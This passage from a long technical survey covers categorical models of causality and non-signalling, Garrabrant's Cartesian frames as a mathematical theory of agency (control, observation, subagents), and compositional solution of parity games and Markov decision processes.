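where in X a′ copies b and b′ is random, in Y b′ copies a and a′ is random, in Z the outputs are random but differ exactly when the inputs differ, and in U both outputs are random and independent. For the inputs a = 0 and b = 1, the sum X + Y + Z gives the outputs (1, 0) a weight of 3/2 and each other pair 1/2. Subtracting 2U takes 1/2 from each, which leaves (1, 0) with certainty. A process that signals both ways is therefore a combination of processes that signal at most one way. Nobody could build the swap from this recipe, because a process can't happen −2 times, but it is useful for checking. A test that gives 1 on X, Y, Z and U gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 on the swap.

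### A connective for "before"

Linear logic has no connective for one-way influence, because ⊗ and ⅋ are both symmetric. Kissinger and Uijlen wrote "Anna before Ben" as A ⊸ (A′ ⊸ B) ⊸ B′. Given Anna's input and any way of turning her output into Ben's input, a process of this type produces Ben's output. This encoding works for simple systems such as bits, but it uses the inputs and outputs separately, so it doesn't apply to an arbitrary pair of types.

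Alessio Guglielmi's logic BV adds a connective for sequence, which Christian Retoré had introduced and which I have been writing as <. It lies between the other two, with arrows from L ⊗ M to L < M and from there to L ⅋ M. It is also its own dual:

(L < M)^⊥ = L^⊥ < M^⊥

Negation exchanges ⊗ and ⅋ but leaves "before" unchanged. If a process presents Anna's side and then Ben's, anyone interacting with it must also deal with Anna's side first.

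BV also has a one-way version of the interchange law from the cooking example:

(A < B) ⊗ (C < D) → (A ⊗ C) < (B ⊗ D)

The left side has two teams that can't signal to each other, each with an earlier and a later laboratory. On the right, the only rule between stages is that the later laboratories can't signal to the earlier ones, so A may send a message to D. Anything that obeys the stricter rules on the left also obeys those on the right, but not vice versa.

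Simmons and Kissinger proved in 2022 that the causal categories are models of BV. They described "before" in terms of signals, requiring that nothing done on Ben's side affects Anna's. They also described it in terms of construction, with Anna's side passing a system to Ben's. The two descriptions agree once one takes the double dual of the second, and they agree for any types, including laboratories that contain further laboratories. (Their categories satisfy slightly different conditions from the 2017 ones, but the classical and quantum examples satisfy both.)

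### Interventions and their surroundings

The construction needs a category in which inputs can be turned into outputs, which excludes infinite-dimensional quantum systems. Hefford and Wilson (2025), in *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions*, start instead from any category with a symmetric ⊗. They first describe what an agent could do at some place in an experiment, for every type of choice and every type of outcome. These collections of possible interventions already have a ⊗ and a "before". They also have a kind of dual, but taking it twice doesn't always give back the original.

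Hefford and Wilson solve this problem with the Chu construction, much as George Mackey's pairs had solved it for infinite-dimensional vector spaces. Each object's rows are interventions, its columns are the contexts that could surround them, and each entry is the result of putting an intervention in a context. Swapping the rows and columns twice gives back the original object.

They proved that, under mild conditions, the Chu construction turns any category with a compatible ⊗ and "before" into a model of BV. The construction sequences two objects by sequencing their interventions and, separately, their contexts. Because both sides follow the same rule, swapping interventions with contexts before sequencing gives the same result as swapping them afterward, so "before" is its own dual. The Chu tensor treats interventions and contexts differently, so ⊗ and ⅋ differ.

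The choice of columns affects what Hefford and Wilson can show about ⅋. For reversible quantum processes, the most general definition of a context includes some that can't act consistently on one half of a joint process. Hefford and Wilson exclude these by allowing only contexts that give the agent a system, keep some memory, and then process what the agent returns. With these columns, ⅋ gives all joint interventions, as in the 2017 category. With the general contexts, they show only that ⅋ lies between the processes with a definite order and all joint processes. They leave the model for infinite-dimensional systems to later research.

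### What the logic settled

Some of the early derivations only confirm what is already clear from the definitions. For example, Kissinger and Uijlen use the distributive arrow that Cockett and Seely identified to show that non-signalling processes are also one-way processes. This follows directly, since Ben can't signal to Anna in a process where nobody can signal.

A better example concerns the surroundings of the two laboratories, which supply their inputs and collect their outputs. Kissinger and Uijlen proved that if the surroundings give a valid result whenever Anna and Ben use separate devices, they also give one when the laboratories contain any non-signalling process, such as a PR box. Earlier work had covered only a narrower class. The proof is short because taking the dual three times is the same as taking it once, so surroundings that work for every separate pair also work for everything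 the double dual adds. For quantum processes, however, direct calculation had already shown that every non-signalling process is a combination of separate pairs with coefficients summing to 1, and the result follows by adding up the terms. Simmons and Kissinger credit that earlier finding to Gus Gutoski and Giulio Chiribella's group.

Kissinger and Uijlen also considered a switch, in which a control system decides whether another system visits Anna's laboratory before or after Ben's. They proved that no fixed order can describe it. If Anna always came first, her output could safely be connected to Ben's input. Setting the control to "Ben first" would then complete a loop back in time, which their axioms forbid for any system that can carry information. The proof covers both classical and quantum switches. Stranger cases can also be given a type in the logic, but physicists discovered them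 by calculation. Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner had found surroundings that let two quantum laboratories win certain games more often than any fixed order allows, and others had found a classical case with three laboratories.

The clearest gain came in 2024, when Simmons and Kissinger found a logic that determines exactly which ways of connecting devices are always safe, from the devices' types alone. Until then, researchers had mostly checked particular kinds of connection case by case. Linear logic and BV allow only safe connections, but they exclude some safe ones. For instance, neither can express that a laboratory with an output and no input can't signal to anyone. The new logic marks such systems and extends Retoré's pomset logic, a close relative of BV.

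One of their examples has two sets of surroundings, the first with places 1 and 2 for devices and the second with places 3 and 4. A joint process may occupy places 2 and 3, with separate devices in 1 and 4. If a second joint process occupies 1 and 4 instead, a message could travel from 1 to 2, across to 3, on to 4 and back to 1, so the connection isn't safe. The same connections are safe for bits and for larger systems, and for classical and quantum devices, so quantum theory allows no extra wirings of this kind.

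When arrows in diagrams show who may signal to whom, a process and its surroundings are compatible exactly if their combined arrows contain no loop, after removing arrows that can't carry a signal. However, a single diagram can't express every restriction. Suppose a machine gives Ben a coin toss and gives Carla the same toss, flipped if Anna's bit is 1. Neither alone learns anything about Anna's bit, but together they can work it out. The machine fits both a diagram with an arrow only from Anna to Ben and one with an arrow only from Anna to Carla, and a full description needs both diagrams.

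### Verdict

Physicists had defined non-signalling without reference to linear logic, and ⊗ picks out exactly the processes they meant. This is better evidence for the connectives than another embedding theorem would be. The 2024 logic meets the second criterion for insight, because it uses the types of an experiment's parts to guarantee that the whole experiment makes sense, and the theorem about switches meets the third. The 2025 construction mainly extends the range of the language, and its test will be whether it yields a new result about infinite-dimensional systems.

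None of this depends on quantum theory, as the example with bits shows. Simmons and Kissinger also read types as communication protocols, and compare their diagrams of signals with statisticians' causal diagrams. The most direct use outside physics so far is in the design of quantum programming languages. *Causality in Pure Quantum Computation with Quantum Control* (2026) proves full abstraction for one such language using a causal category, and *Higher-Order Programs with Indefinite Causal Orders* (2026) uses another causal category to interpret programs that don't fix the order of their operations. Many processes in computer science may do any of several things with no probabilities attached. The original construction doesn't cover these, because sets and relations fail one of its axioms.

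It is even more limited as a theory of agents. Anna and Ben can choose what to do, and the types determine whether those choices can affect anyone else. But every permitted test gives 1 on every permitted process, so the types contain no payoffs and cannot give Anna a reason to send Ben a message.

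## Cartesian frames from 2020: Chu spaces as a theory of agency

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Chu spaces to study what an agent can make happen and what it can take into account when it chooses, which is a broader question than who can signal to whom. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) represents an agent and its environment as a table. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, each column is a way the environment can be, and each entry is the possible world that results. A Cartesian frame is mathematically identical to a Chu space, but Garrabrant gave it a new name because the interpretation is new and leads to different questions.

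### Starting from choice

The usual loop between agent and environment assumes actions, observations and time steps, which Garrabrant wanted to derive. A modeller using the loop has to decide whether a person at a computer outputs mouse movements or words. A frame makes this choice matter less because it records only which worlds the person can bring about. Garrabrant compares the project to working out a game's order of moves from its payoff table.

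The same worlds can have many frames. In an example from Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, the agent can be a whole sports team, with its opponents in the environment, or a single player, with the other players on both teams in the environment. Abel and colleagues left a formal account of frames to later work, and Garrabrant's definition is a candidate for that account, at least for choosing the boundary between agent and environment.

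Replacing each world with its payoffs turns a frame into an ordinary game. But the theory is about what agents could do, not what they want to or should do.

### Umbrellas and a meteor

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. The four possible worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). An agent that can't see the weather has this frame, which I will call Blind:

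| Blind | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

An agent that sees the weather first has two more options:

| Sighted | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds. If a · e is the entry in row a and column e, the definitions are:

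- S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, so that a · e is in S for every e.
- S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is observable if, for any rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that carries out the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". In each column e, a · e must equal a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a₁ · e if it isn't.

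In Blind, the agent can ensure {ur, us} by carrying an umbrella and {nr, ns} by not carrying one. It can also ensure any set that contains either of these, which makes seven sets in all. It controls only the first two. It can't observe rain, because no row has the agent carrying an umbrella in the rain and leaving it at home in the sun.

In Sighted, the agent can also ensure {ur, ns}, where the umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, where it doesn't, so it controls both of these too. It can also observe rain and sun. Carrying the umbrella and matching the weather have the same status in the frame, though someone might call the first a basic action and the second a policy built from it.

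In a third frame, Meteor, the agent has the same four options, but a new column has the entry m in every row. In that column, a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains m, so the agent can ensure only sets that include m and can prevent only sets that don't. It controls nothing. Counting the empty set and the set of all worlds, which are always observable here, gives these totals:

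| Frame | Ensurable sets | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Sighted | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Meteor | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The agent in Meteor even counts as observing the meteor, because all its policies have the same result in that column.

### Control excludes observation

No property is both observable and controllable in a frame with at least one column. The proof starts by showing that if a property S is observable, each column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

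1. Suppose instead that some column e has a₀ · e in S and a₁ · e outside S.
2. Since S is observable, there is a row a for the policy "if S, do a₁; otherwise, do a₀".
3. If a · e is in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S.
4. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory.

If S is controllable, then one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column therefore contains worlds both inside and outside S, so S is not observable.

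The policy in step 2 resembles the sentence "this sentence is false". Similarly, an agent that could observe whether it was about to carry an umbrella could decide to do the opposite. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi had already made the related argument that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while deciding between them.

Garrabrant explains that observing S means being able to base one's choice on S, and acknowledges that this has counterintuitive results. A bystander with only one option observes everything, because there are no different options to combine into a policy. An agent that can choose any world observes nothing informative. Observability also depends on how finely we describe the world. If we describe Blind's worlds only by their weather, its two rows become identical, and rain becomes observable without the agent having learned anything.

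### Dividing an agent

Shah illustrates subagents with Alice, who either cooks or eats out. To make the example concrete, suppose she can cook curry or soup, or eat at a café or a pizzeria. Nothing else affects the outcome, so her frame has four rows and one column.

If Alice commits to eating out, the rows for curry and soup disappear. The result is an additive subagent, which has some of the original rows and all of the original columns. It resembles Alice's future self after she makes a promise.

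Alternatively, someone else might decide whether she cooks, and leave the details to her. This is called externalizing the decision, because it moves from the agent to the environment. Alice then needs a plan for either case:

| | Told to cook | Told to eat out |
|---|---|---|
| Curry or café | curry | café |
| Curry or pizzeria | curry | pizzeria |
| Soup or café | soup | café |
| Soup or pizzeria | soup | pizzeria |

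The agent in this table is a multiplicative subagent, like one member of a team. In general, suppose three choices x, y and z determine the world. If the whole agent chooses x and y, a subagent that chooses only x has y and z in its environment.

Internalizing goes in the other direction. If Alice takes over the decision about whether to cook, she chooses a row and a column of the table together. There are eight combinations, but each outcome occurs twice, so merging duplicates recovers her four original options.

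Assuming is the environment's version of committing, and it removes columns instead of rows. If we assume there is no meteor, Meteor becomes Sighted again, and the agent regains its four controllable sets.

*cartesian frames definitions*, a list compiled from Garrabrant's posts, also gives a general definition of subagents. A subagent plays a game against its own environment, and the outcome of that game is the larger agent's choice. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be split into additive and multiplicative steps. This works because the larger agent can first commit to the choices that can occur in the subagent's game. Everything besides the subagent's own choice that helps determine which of them occurs can then move into the environment.

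Multiplicative subagents don't always combine by the tensor. As we saw with Or ⊗ Or, when two people have a button each, the tensor adds columns for a third person who doesn't exist. Garrabrant therefore allows combinations that leave out such columns.

### Four ways to see the rain

Garrabrant later gave eight equivalent definitions of observability, based on four ideas. One is the conditional policy above, and the other three describe how to take an agent apart and put it back together.

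The additive definition uses two agents, one that assumes rain and one that assumes sun, each with two rows and one column. Combining them with & gives a row for every pair of choices and keeps both columns, so the result is exactly Sighted. Blind doesn't split this way.

The multiplicative definition uses a team. One member decides about the umbrella if it rains and can't affect anything if it is sunny, and the other does the reverse. Their frames are:

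| Rain member | Rain | Sun, umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us | ns |
| No umbrella | nr | us | ns |

| Sun member | Sun | Rain, umbrella | Rain, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | us | ur | nr |
| No umbrella | ns | ur | nr |

A column of their tensor is a pair of functions, each from one member's two rows to the other's three columns. There are 9 × 9 = 81 such pairs, but only two, one for rain and one for sun, give the same world in both tables for every pair of rows. The tensor therefore has four rows and two columns, and is again Sighted.

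The additive version treats unobserved weather as impossible, while the multiplicative version keeps it possible but gives one team member no power in it. Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative version because it should be easier to adapt to imperfect observation, where a team member has only a small effect in the wrong weather.

The last definition uses internalizing and externalizing. If we put the weather under the agent's control in Blind, the agent can choose any of the four worlds. If we then give the weather back to the environment, the agent needs a plan for each kind of weather, so the result is Sighted. Applying the same two steps to Sighted also gives Sighted. Rain is observable exactly when these steps leave the frame unchanged, apart from duplicates.

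### Time as lost control

Each row of a frame can be a plan for a whole sequence of moves, even though the frame doesn't represent time explicitly. Suppose Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees that and chooses the third.

Yosef's frame has eight rows because he has two choices for the first digit and four rules for basing the third on the second. It has four columns because Zoe has four rules for basing the second digit on the first. Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame, because in the column where Zoe copies him, it depends on his own first digit, which the lemma above rules out.

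We externalize the first digit to represent Yosef after his first move. The environment now determines the first two digits, which gives four columns after merging duplicates. Yosef has 16 rows, one for each way of choosing the third digit based on the first two. He can observe the second digit but no longer controls the first.

The same happens whenever we describe each moment by the history of the world up to that point and externalize this history. As time passes, the agent's ensurable and controllable sets can only shrink, and its observable sets can only grow. This connects two features of time that are separate assumptions in the usual loop, but it doesn't explain why time has a direction, since the modeller supplies the sequence of histories.

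### What morphisms add

Most of the results so far are about tables and need no category theory. The definitions of control and observation use only rows and columns, and so does the proof that they exclude each other. But the multiplicative definition of observability needs morphisms, because each column of a tensor comes from a morphism.

Morphisms also provide a way to compare agents. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) restates ensurability with a frame that has one row and a column for each world in S. A morphism from this frame to C exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S. Morphisms compose, so if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can. Garrabrant therefore treats D's agent as at least as strong as C's.

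Van Benthem's theorem already covered this, because "there is a row such that every entry is in S" is a flow formula. The theorem doesn't apply to observability, whose definition begins with "for any two rows", and morphisms don't always preserve it. For example, an agent that always carries an umbrella counts as able to observe rain because it has only one option, but there is a morphism from its frame to Blind, where rain is not observable.

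Morphisms can distinguish agents with the same ensurable sets. A player in matching pennies can't guarantee a match or a mismatch, and neither can a bystander who watches somebody else toss a coin to decide the result. But there is no morphism from the player's frame to the bystander's, because the player can get either result against any given move by the opponent.

Garrabrant also proves two rules about combining agents. If the environment picks which of two frames to play, the agent can ensure exactly what it could ensure in both. If the agent picks, it can ensure whatever it could ensure in either (apart from a degenerate case with no rows or columns). Garrabrant first thought that the second rule also held for control, but Ramana Kumar found a counterexample. In terms of bells, the counterexample combines Or with a bell that rings only if both sides press. The row side controls neither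 bell, because it can guarantee only ringing in Or and only silence in the second bell. If it can choose which bell to play, it can guarantee either outcome. So we can work out what the combined agent controls from the lists of sets it can ensure in each part, but not from what it controls in each part alone.

### Older theories of power

Economists and logicians had studied ensurability long before Cartesian frames. In 1982 Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions into the theory of voting. An effectivity function lists, for each group of people, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. If three people vote by majority on whether to paint a fence red or blue, any two can force red, and one alone can't force either color. We can get the same list from frames by using the group's joint votes as rows and everyone else's as columns.

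Rohit Parikh's game logic, from the 1980s, contains Garrabrant's two rules about choosing between games. In 2001 Marc Pauly studied which effectivity functions come from games. One of his conditions is that if one group can force S and a separate group can force T, together they can force both. The tensor of two frames satisfies the same condition. If one teammate's row stays inside S and the other's stays inside T, every entry for the pair is in both sets, because the tensor requires the two tables to agree.

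Another precursor is the logic of "seeing to it that", which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff presented in 1988. At each moment, an agent's choice narrows the possible histories of the world. The agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history that remains. Choices by different agents must be independent, so every combination is possible, just as every row of a frame meets every column. Porello and Troquard's linear logic of agency draws on this tradition.

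A common version of the logic adds that the result must not have been inevitable. This is weaker than control. The agent in Meteor can see to it that there is either an umbrella or a meteor, and that result isn't inevitable, but the agent doesn't control it because it can't prevent the meteor. Garrabrant discusses counting ensurable sets as an agent's outputs instead, which would avoid this loss of control.

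The older theories mostly keep the list of agents fixed. Cartesian frames add operations that change an agent's boundary, and a corresponding definition of observation.

### Choice without reasons

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah recommends Cartesian frames as a way of thinking about agency, but warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Shah's first example makes the reason clear. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't:

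| | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| Traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Lets it out | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and prevent it from being hot. Shah chose the example because treating the atmosphere as an agent is unnatural. The definitions apply anyway, much as Pratt's account of the mind applied to pet rocks.

Cartesian frames assume that an agent can freely choose among its options. Emmy's frame would have an entry for taking the five-dollar bill, even though she was certain to take the ten. The frame doesn't explain how someone who is part of a deterministic world could work out that entry.

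Frames also lack probabilities, so the meteor column removes all of the agent's control even if the chance of a meteor is one in a billion. We can assume there will be no meteor, but the theory has no rule for when this is reasonable. A player in matching pennies can win half the time by tossing a coin, but a frame shows this only if we replace its rows with random strategies and its worlds with lotteries.

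A frame also leaves out how much computation an agent needs to choose a row. In a frame whose rows are complete chess strategies, at least one player can guarantee a draw or better, though nobody knows which row to use.

### Corrections and applications

Garrabrant deleted the claim that Kumar had refuted. Commenters on later posts found gaps in other proofs, several of them involving agents with no options, and most of the repairs were small. Kumar also formalized a version of the theory in the proof assistant HOL4, which was sensible in a subject where "trivial" proofs can contain mistakes. A proof assistant can't check, however, whether the definitions capture what we mean by control.

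Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote the theory for philosophers in the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames*, according to Garrabrant (2021). Garrabrant and colleagues suggest uses in decision theory and the study of knowledge, and leave probability to future work. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong compared frames with what he called generalised models, which describe a world by its features and assign probabilities to combinations of them.

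*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses frames to model several optimizers in one world, because frames separate an agent from its environment while still treating the agent as part of the world. Hefford and Wilson's Chu spaces of interventions and contexts have nearly the same interpretation.

### From frames to factored sets

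By 2021 Garrabrant had become dissatisfied with frames, because a frame starts from a function of two independent choices and Garrabrant wanted to derive this structure as well. Another motive, Garrabrant told Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, was that agents act on simplified models of the future. The usual causal diagrams, developed by Judea Pearl, have trouble when one variable is a rough copy of another.

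A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities with a list of questions, called factors, such that each combination of answers fits exactly one possibility. For the four umbrella worlds, the factors can be "Is it raining?" and "Is there an umbrella?", or "Is it raining?" and "Does the umbrella match the weather?"

The choice of factors determines an order in time. One variable comes before another if the other depends on all the same factors and possibly more. With the second list, the weather depends on one factor and the umbrella on both, so the weather comes first.

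Data can help choose between the lists. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a person's umbrella matches the weather on 90% of both rainy and sunny days. The weather and the match are then independent, but the umbrella and the match aren't, because the person is right on 79% of days with an umbrella and 95% of days without one. The weather and the umbrella aren't independent either. Only the list with weather and match has independent variables as its factors, so Garrabrant's method places the weather before the umbrella. This assumes that the independence isn't a coincidence. Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf used a similar asymmetry in 2010 to distinguish causes from effects.

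In 2024 Garrabrant and five coauthors defined independence for this approach purely in terms of factors. They proved that two variables are independent in this sense exactly when they are statistically independent for every way of assigning separate probabilities to the factors. The theorem extends a central result about Pearl's diagrams to cases where some variables are functions of others.

Agents became harder to define. Garrabrant told Filan that a large team's decision should screen off a member from the world, meaning that once we know the decision, learning more about the member reveals nothing more about the world. But this condition is symmetric between the member and the world, unlike the definition of a subagent in frames, so Garrabrant suspected that the translation had lost something.

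### Frames and boundaries

*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) compares frames with Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of living things. A boundary divides objects into those inside an agent and those outside. A frame, in this post's sense, divides the state of the world into two independent parts. Every boundary gives a frame, since the objects inside and outside have their own states, but some frames don't come from boundaries. In the umbrella example, one of the two parts can be whether the umbrella matches the weather, which doesn't correspond to any physical object. Garrabrant needs frames to describe things such as genes, ideas and algorithms, which aren't particular collections of atoms.

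Real boundaries also have some thickness. A cell's inside and outside affect each other through its membrane, so they aren't independent. Garrabrant therefore requires only that they be independent given the state of the membrane.

Critch replied that "boundary" should cover social boundaries too, and proposed renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant accepted the broader use of "boundary" but saw little benefit in renaming frames. Garrabrant's view of factored sets changed more. They had largely been an attempt to find the one true set of factors underlying the world, but by 2022 Garrabrant no longer expected there to be one.

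### Verdict

The theorem that nothing is both observable and controllable meets the third criterion for insight, because it excludes a class of agents. Its proof is no less insightful for taking only a few lines and using no category theory. The theorem's dependence on a strict definition of observation, under which a bystander observes everything, is a more serious concern. The rules for combining ensurable sets meet the second criterion, but they come mainly from the earlier work on games.

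The most original part of Cartesian frames is the set of operations for redrawing an agent's boundary. They let us answer vague questions about where an agent ends by calculation, and prove that treating an agent's past decisions as part of its environment can never increase what the agent controls or reduce what it observes. But the theory hardly uses the deeper results about Chu spaces, such as full completeness. It borrows constructions from linear logic, while most of its ideas about agency are its own.

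## Solving games and decision processes part by part, from 2021

A Cartesian frame shows what an agent can guarantee, but it doesn't help the agent find the right row. Computer scientists have algorithms for finding winning strategies in games with finitely many positions, but large games can take too much time or memory. Since 2021, Kazuki Watanabe of Japan's National Institute of Informatics and several colleagues have been solving such games part by part.

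### A token that never stops

In a parity game, two players, Anna and Ben, move a token along arrows between positions. Each position has a number and belongs to one of the players, who chooses the next move from there. A player who can't move loses. If play goes on forever, Anna wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even, and Ben wins if it is odd.

This rule is useful for checking programs that are supposed to run for ever. Suppose Anna plays a server and Ben plays its customers. Positions where a customer is waiting are numbered 1, positions where the server has just answered are numbered 2, and all others are numbered 0. If the server keeps answering, 2 comes up infinitely often and Anna wins. If it eventually leaves a customer waiting for ever, the largest recurring number is 1 and Ben wins. Larger numbers can express more complicated requirements.

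One player always has a winning strategy that depends only on the token's current position. The best known algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Piedeleu (2025), in *The Algebra of Parity Games*, lists the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as an open question. Even a fast algorithm can take too long if there are too many positions, and ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states.

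A Markov decision process (MDP) has one decision maker, and chance takes the place of the opponent. The aim is to find the plan with the highest probability of reaching a goal, or the highest expected reward. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) write in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* that standard tools can handle about ten million states. Beyond that, storing all the transition probabilities takes too much memory.

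### Two plans for one room

In *A Compositional Approach to Parity Games* (2021), Watanabe, Asada and colleagues cut a game into pieces with entrances and exits. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (2023), Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues did the same for Markov decision processes (MDPs). In both cases, the difficulty is that the best way to play a piece depends on where its exits lead.

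Suppose a robot has to carry tea across a room that has a front exit and a back exit. If it goes carefully, it leaves by the front or the back with probability 0.5 each. If it goes fast, it leaves by the front with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls over. Going fast is better if the back exit leads to the street, where the robot gets lost, but going carefully is better if the back exit leads straight back to the entrance, because the robot can keep trying until it succeeds.

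A summary of the room therefore has to keep both plans, as the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0). It can drop a plan with the pair (0.4, 0.3), because going carefully is better for both exits.

Now join two copies of the room with a corridor between them. The first room's back exit leads to the street. The second room's back exit leads to the corridor, where the robot finds its way to the second room's entrance again with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks down. If the robot is careful in the second room, its probability x of getting through satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × x, so x = 5/6. If it goes fast there, the probability is 0.6. That leaves four combinations:

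| First room | Second room | Probability of delivering the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Careful | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.50 |
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 × 5/6 ≈ 0.42 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

If the room's floor plan has a thousand positions, the whole model has more than two thousand, but a solver needs to analyse the room only once and can then work with its two pairs. One analysis is also enough for a building with a hundred copies of the room.

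Expected rewards on their own are not enough for a summary. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for getting through the first room and 20 for the second. Write p for the probability of getting through a part of the route, and r for the expected reward, counting only the runs that get through. The first room has p₁ = 0.6 and r₁ = 6, and the rest has p₂ = 5/6 and r₂ = 50/3. The rule for joining them is

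r = p₁r₂ + r₁p₂ = 10 + 5 = 15,

which is right, since the robot earns 30 points with probability 0.5. The rule uses the probabilities as well as the rewards. Watanabe and colleagues looked for the smallest summary that makes joining possible, and found that adding the probabilities is enough.

### Two-way traffic

The robot can go back and forth between the corridor and the second room. To describe this, Watanabe's group uses the Int construction, which André Joyal, Ross Street and Dominic Verity published in 1996. It starts with one-way pieces, which have all their entrances on the left and all their exits on the right, and an operation that feeds an exit back to an entrance.

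A two-way piece can be redrawn as a one-way piece with the same entrances and exits. The corridor has an entrance at each end and an exit on the right, so it becomes a one-way piece with two entrances and one exit. The room becomes a one-way piece with one entrance and two exits. Joining them means connecting the corridor's exit to the room's entrance, and the room's back exit to the corridor's second entrance.

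Every two-way connection is thus a one-way connection plus feedback. The laws for one-way pieces imply those for two-way pieces, including the law that the order of assembly doesn't matter. The same construction applies to summaries, so the summary of a two-way whole always follows from the summaries of its pieces.

The effect of feedback is a sum over the number of trips round the loop. For the second room it is

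0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4² + … = 5/6,

where 0.4 is the probability of leaving by the back and returning to the entrance. Watanabe and colleagues point out that this is Girard's execution formula, which describes cut elimination in linear logic as a path that goes back and forth between two proofs.

The two-way categories are ∗-autonomous, but ⊗ and ⅋ coincide in them, so they allow the loops that the cut rule for session types excludes. These loops are harmless because looping forever has a definite result. For example, a robot that loops forever never delivers the tea, and in a parity game the numbers on the loop determine the winner.

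### Timings against a rival

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) describes the 2023 algorithm as the first for checking MDPs built in this way. Watanabe and colleagues implemented it in a Python program called CompMDP and ran it on a dual-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They designed three families of test models:

- Patrol has tasks inside rooms, rooms inside floors, floors inside buildings, and buildings inside a neighbourhood.
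- Wholesale has four similar layers, but more loops and more choices. Its smallest piece has 5,000 positions.
- Packets sends 50 batches of 100 data packets, any of which may fail.

The first experiment measured the benefit of reuse. The program solved each model three times, and each time the researchers disguised more of the identical pieces as different ones. Times are in seconds:

| Model | Positions | All copies recognised | Twice as many distinct pieces | Three or four times as many |
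|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol1 | 100 million | 21 | 42 | 83 |
| Patrol4 | 1 billion | 30 | 60 | 121 |
| Wholesale1 | 100 million | 130 | 260 | 394 |
| Wholesale3 | 200 million | 6 | 12 | 23 |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct pieces, so most of the saving disappears if a model has little repetition.

The second experiment compared CompMDP with PRISM, a well-established tool that solves a model as a whole. CompMDP can also leave some pieces unsplit and pass them to PRISM. The time limit was 1,200 seconds:

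| Model | Positions | Split completely | Split partly | PRISM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets1 | 250,000 | over 1,200 | 1 | 65 |
| Patrol5 | 100 million | 22 | 22 | over 1,200 |
| Wholesale5 | 50 million | over 1,200 | 14 | over 1,200 |

Splitting a model completely can be much worse than not splitting it at all. The lower layer of Packets, for example, is large and has no clear structure, so analysing it position by position took too long. The best amount of splitting isn't known in advance, and the researchers recommend starting with half of the layers. The method also slows down when a piece has many plans that might be best somewhere, since the summary has to keep them all.

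These speed-ups are large, but the models suit the method because they contain many copies of the same pieces. The comparison also includes only one other tool, PRISM. It could not be tried on the first four Patrol models or the first four Wholesale models, because translating them into its format made them too large.

The 2023 method goes through every plan for a piece before discarding the bad ones. In 2024, Watanabe and colleagues replaced this step with an approximation. If we plot each plan's probabilities of reaching the exits as a point, the best trade-offs form a Pareto curve. For the room with the tea robot, this curve is the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0), since the robot can choose randomly between the plans. For complicated pieces, the new method computes a few points that bound the curve from above and below. It can handle models with billions of states and gives a guaranteed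 margin of error for the final answer.

### What Anna can guarantee at the door

A summary of a piece of a parity game has to record numbers as well as the exit, because the exit may lead back into the piece, and then the numbers inside will repeat. Watanabe and colleagues therefore define a result as an exit together with the largest number seen on the way there. For each entrance, they list the sets of results that Anna can confine the play to, with Ben choosing among the results in the set. They adapted these summaries from a model of linear logic by Charles Grellois and Paul-André Melliès, in which a point of !A is a set of points of A labelled with numbers.

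Watanabe (2025), in *Pareto Fronts for Compositionally Solving String Diagrams of Parity Games*, shortens the lists by ranking the numbers. If the numbers run from 0 to 4, Anna's order from worst to best is 3, 1, 0, 2, 4. A large even number helps her most because it outweighs smaller odd ones. Only guarantees that no other guarantee beats need to stay. In one of Watanabe's examples, three remain:

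1. Anna leaves by the left exit, having seen a 1.
2. She leaves by the right exit, having seen a 1.
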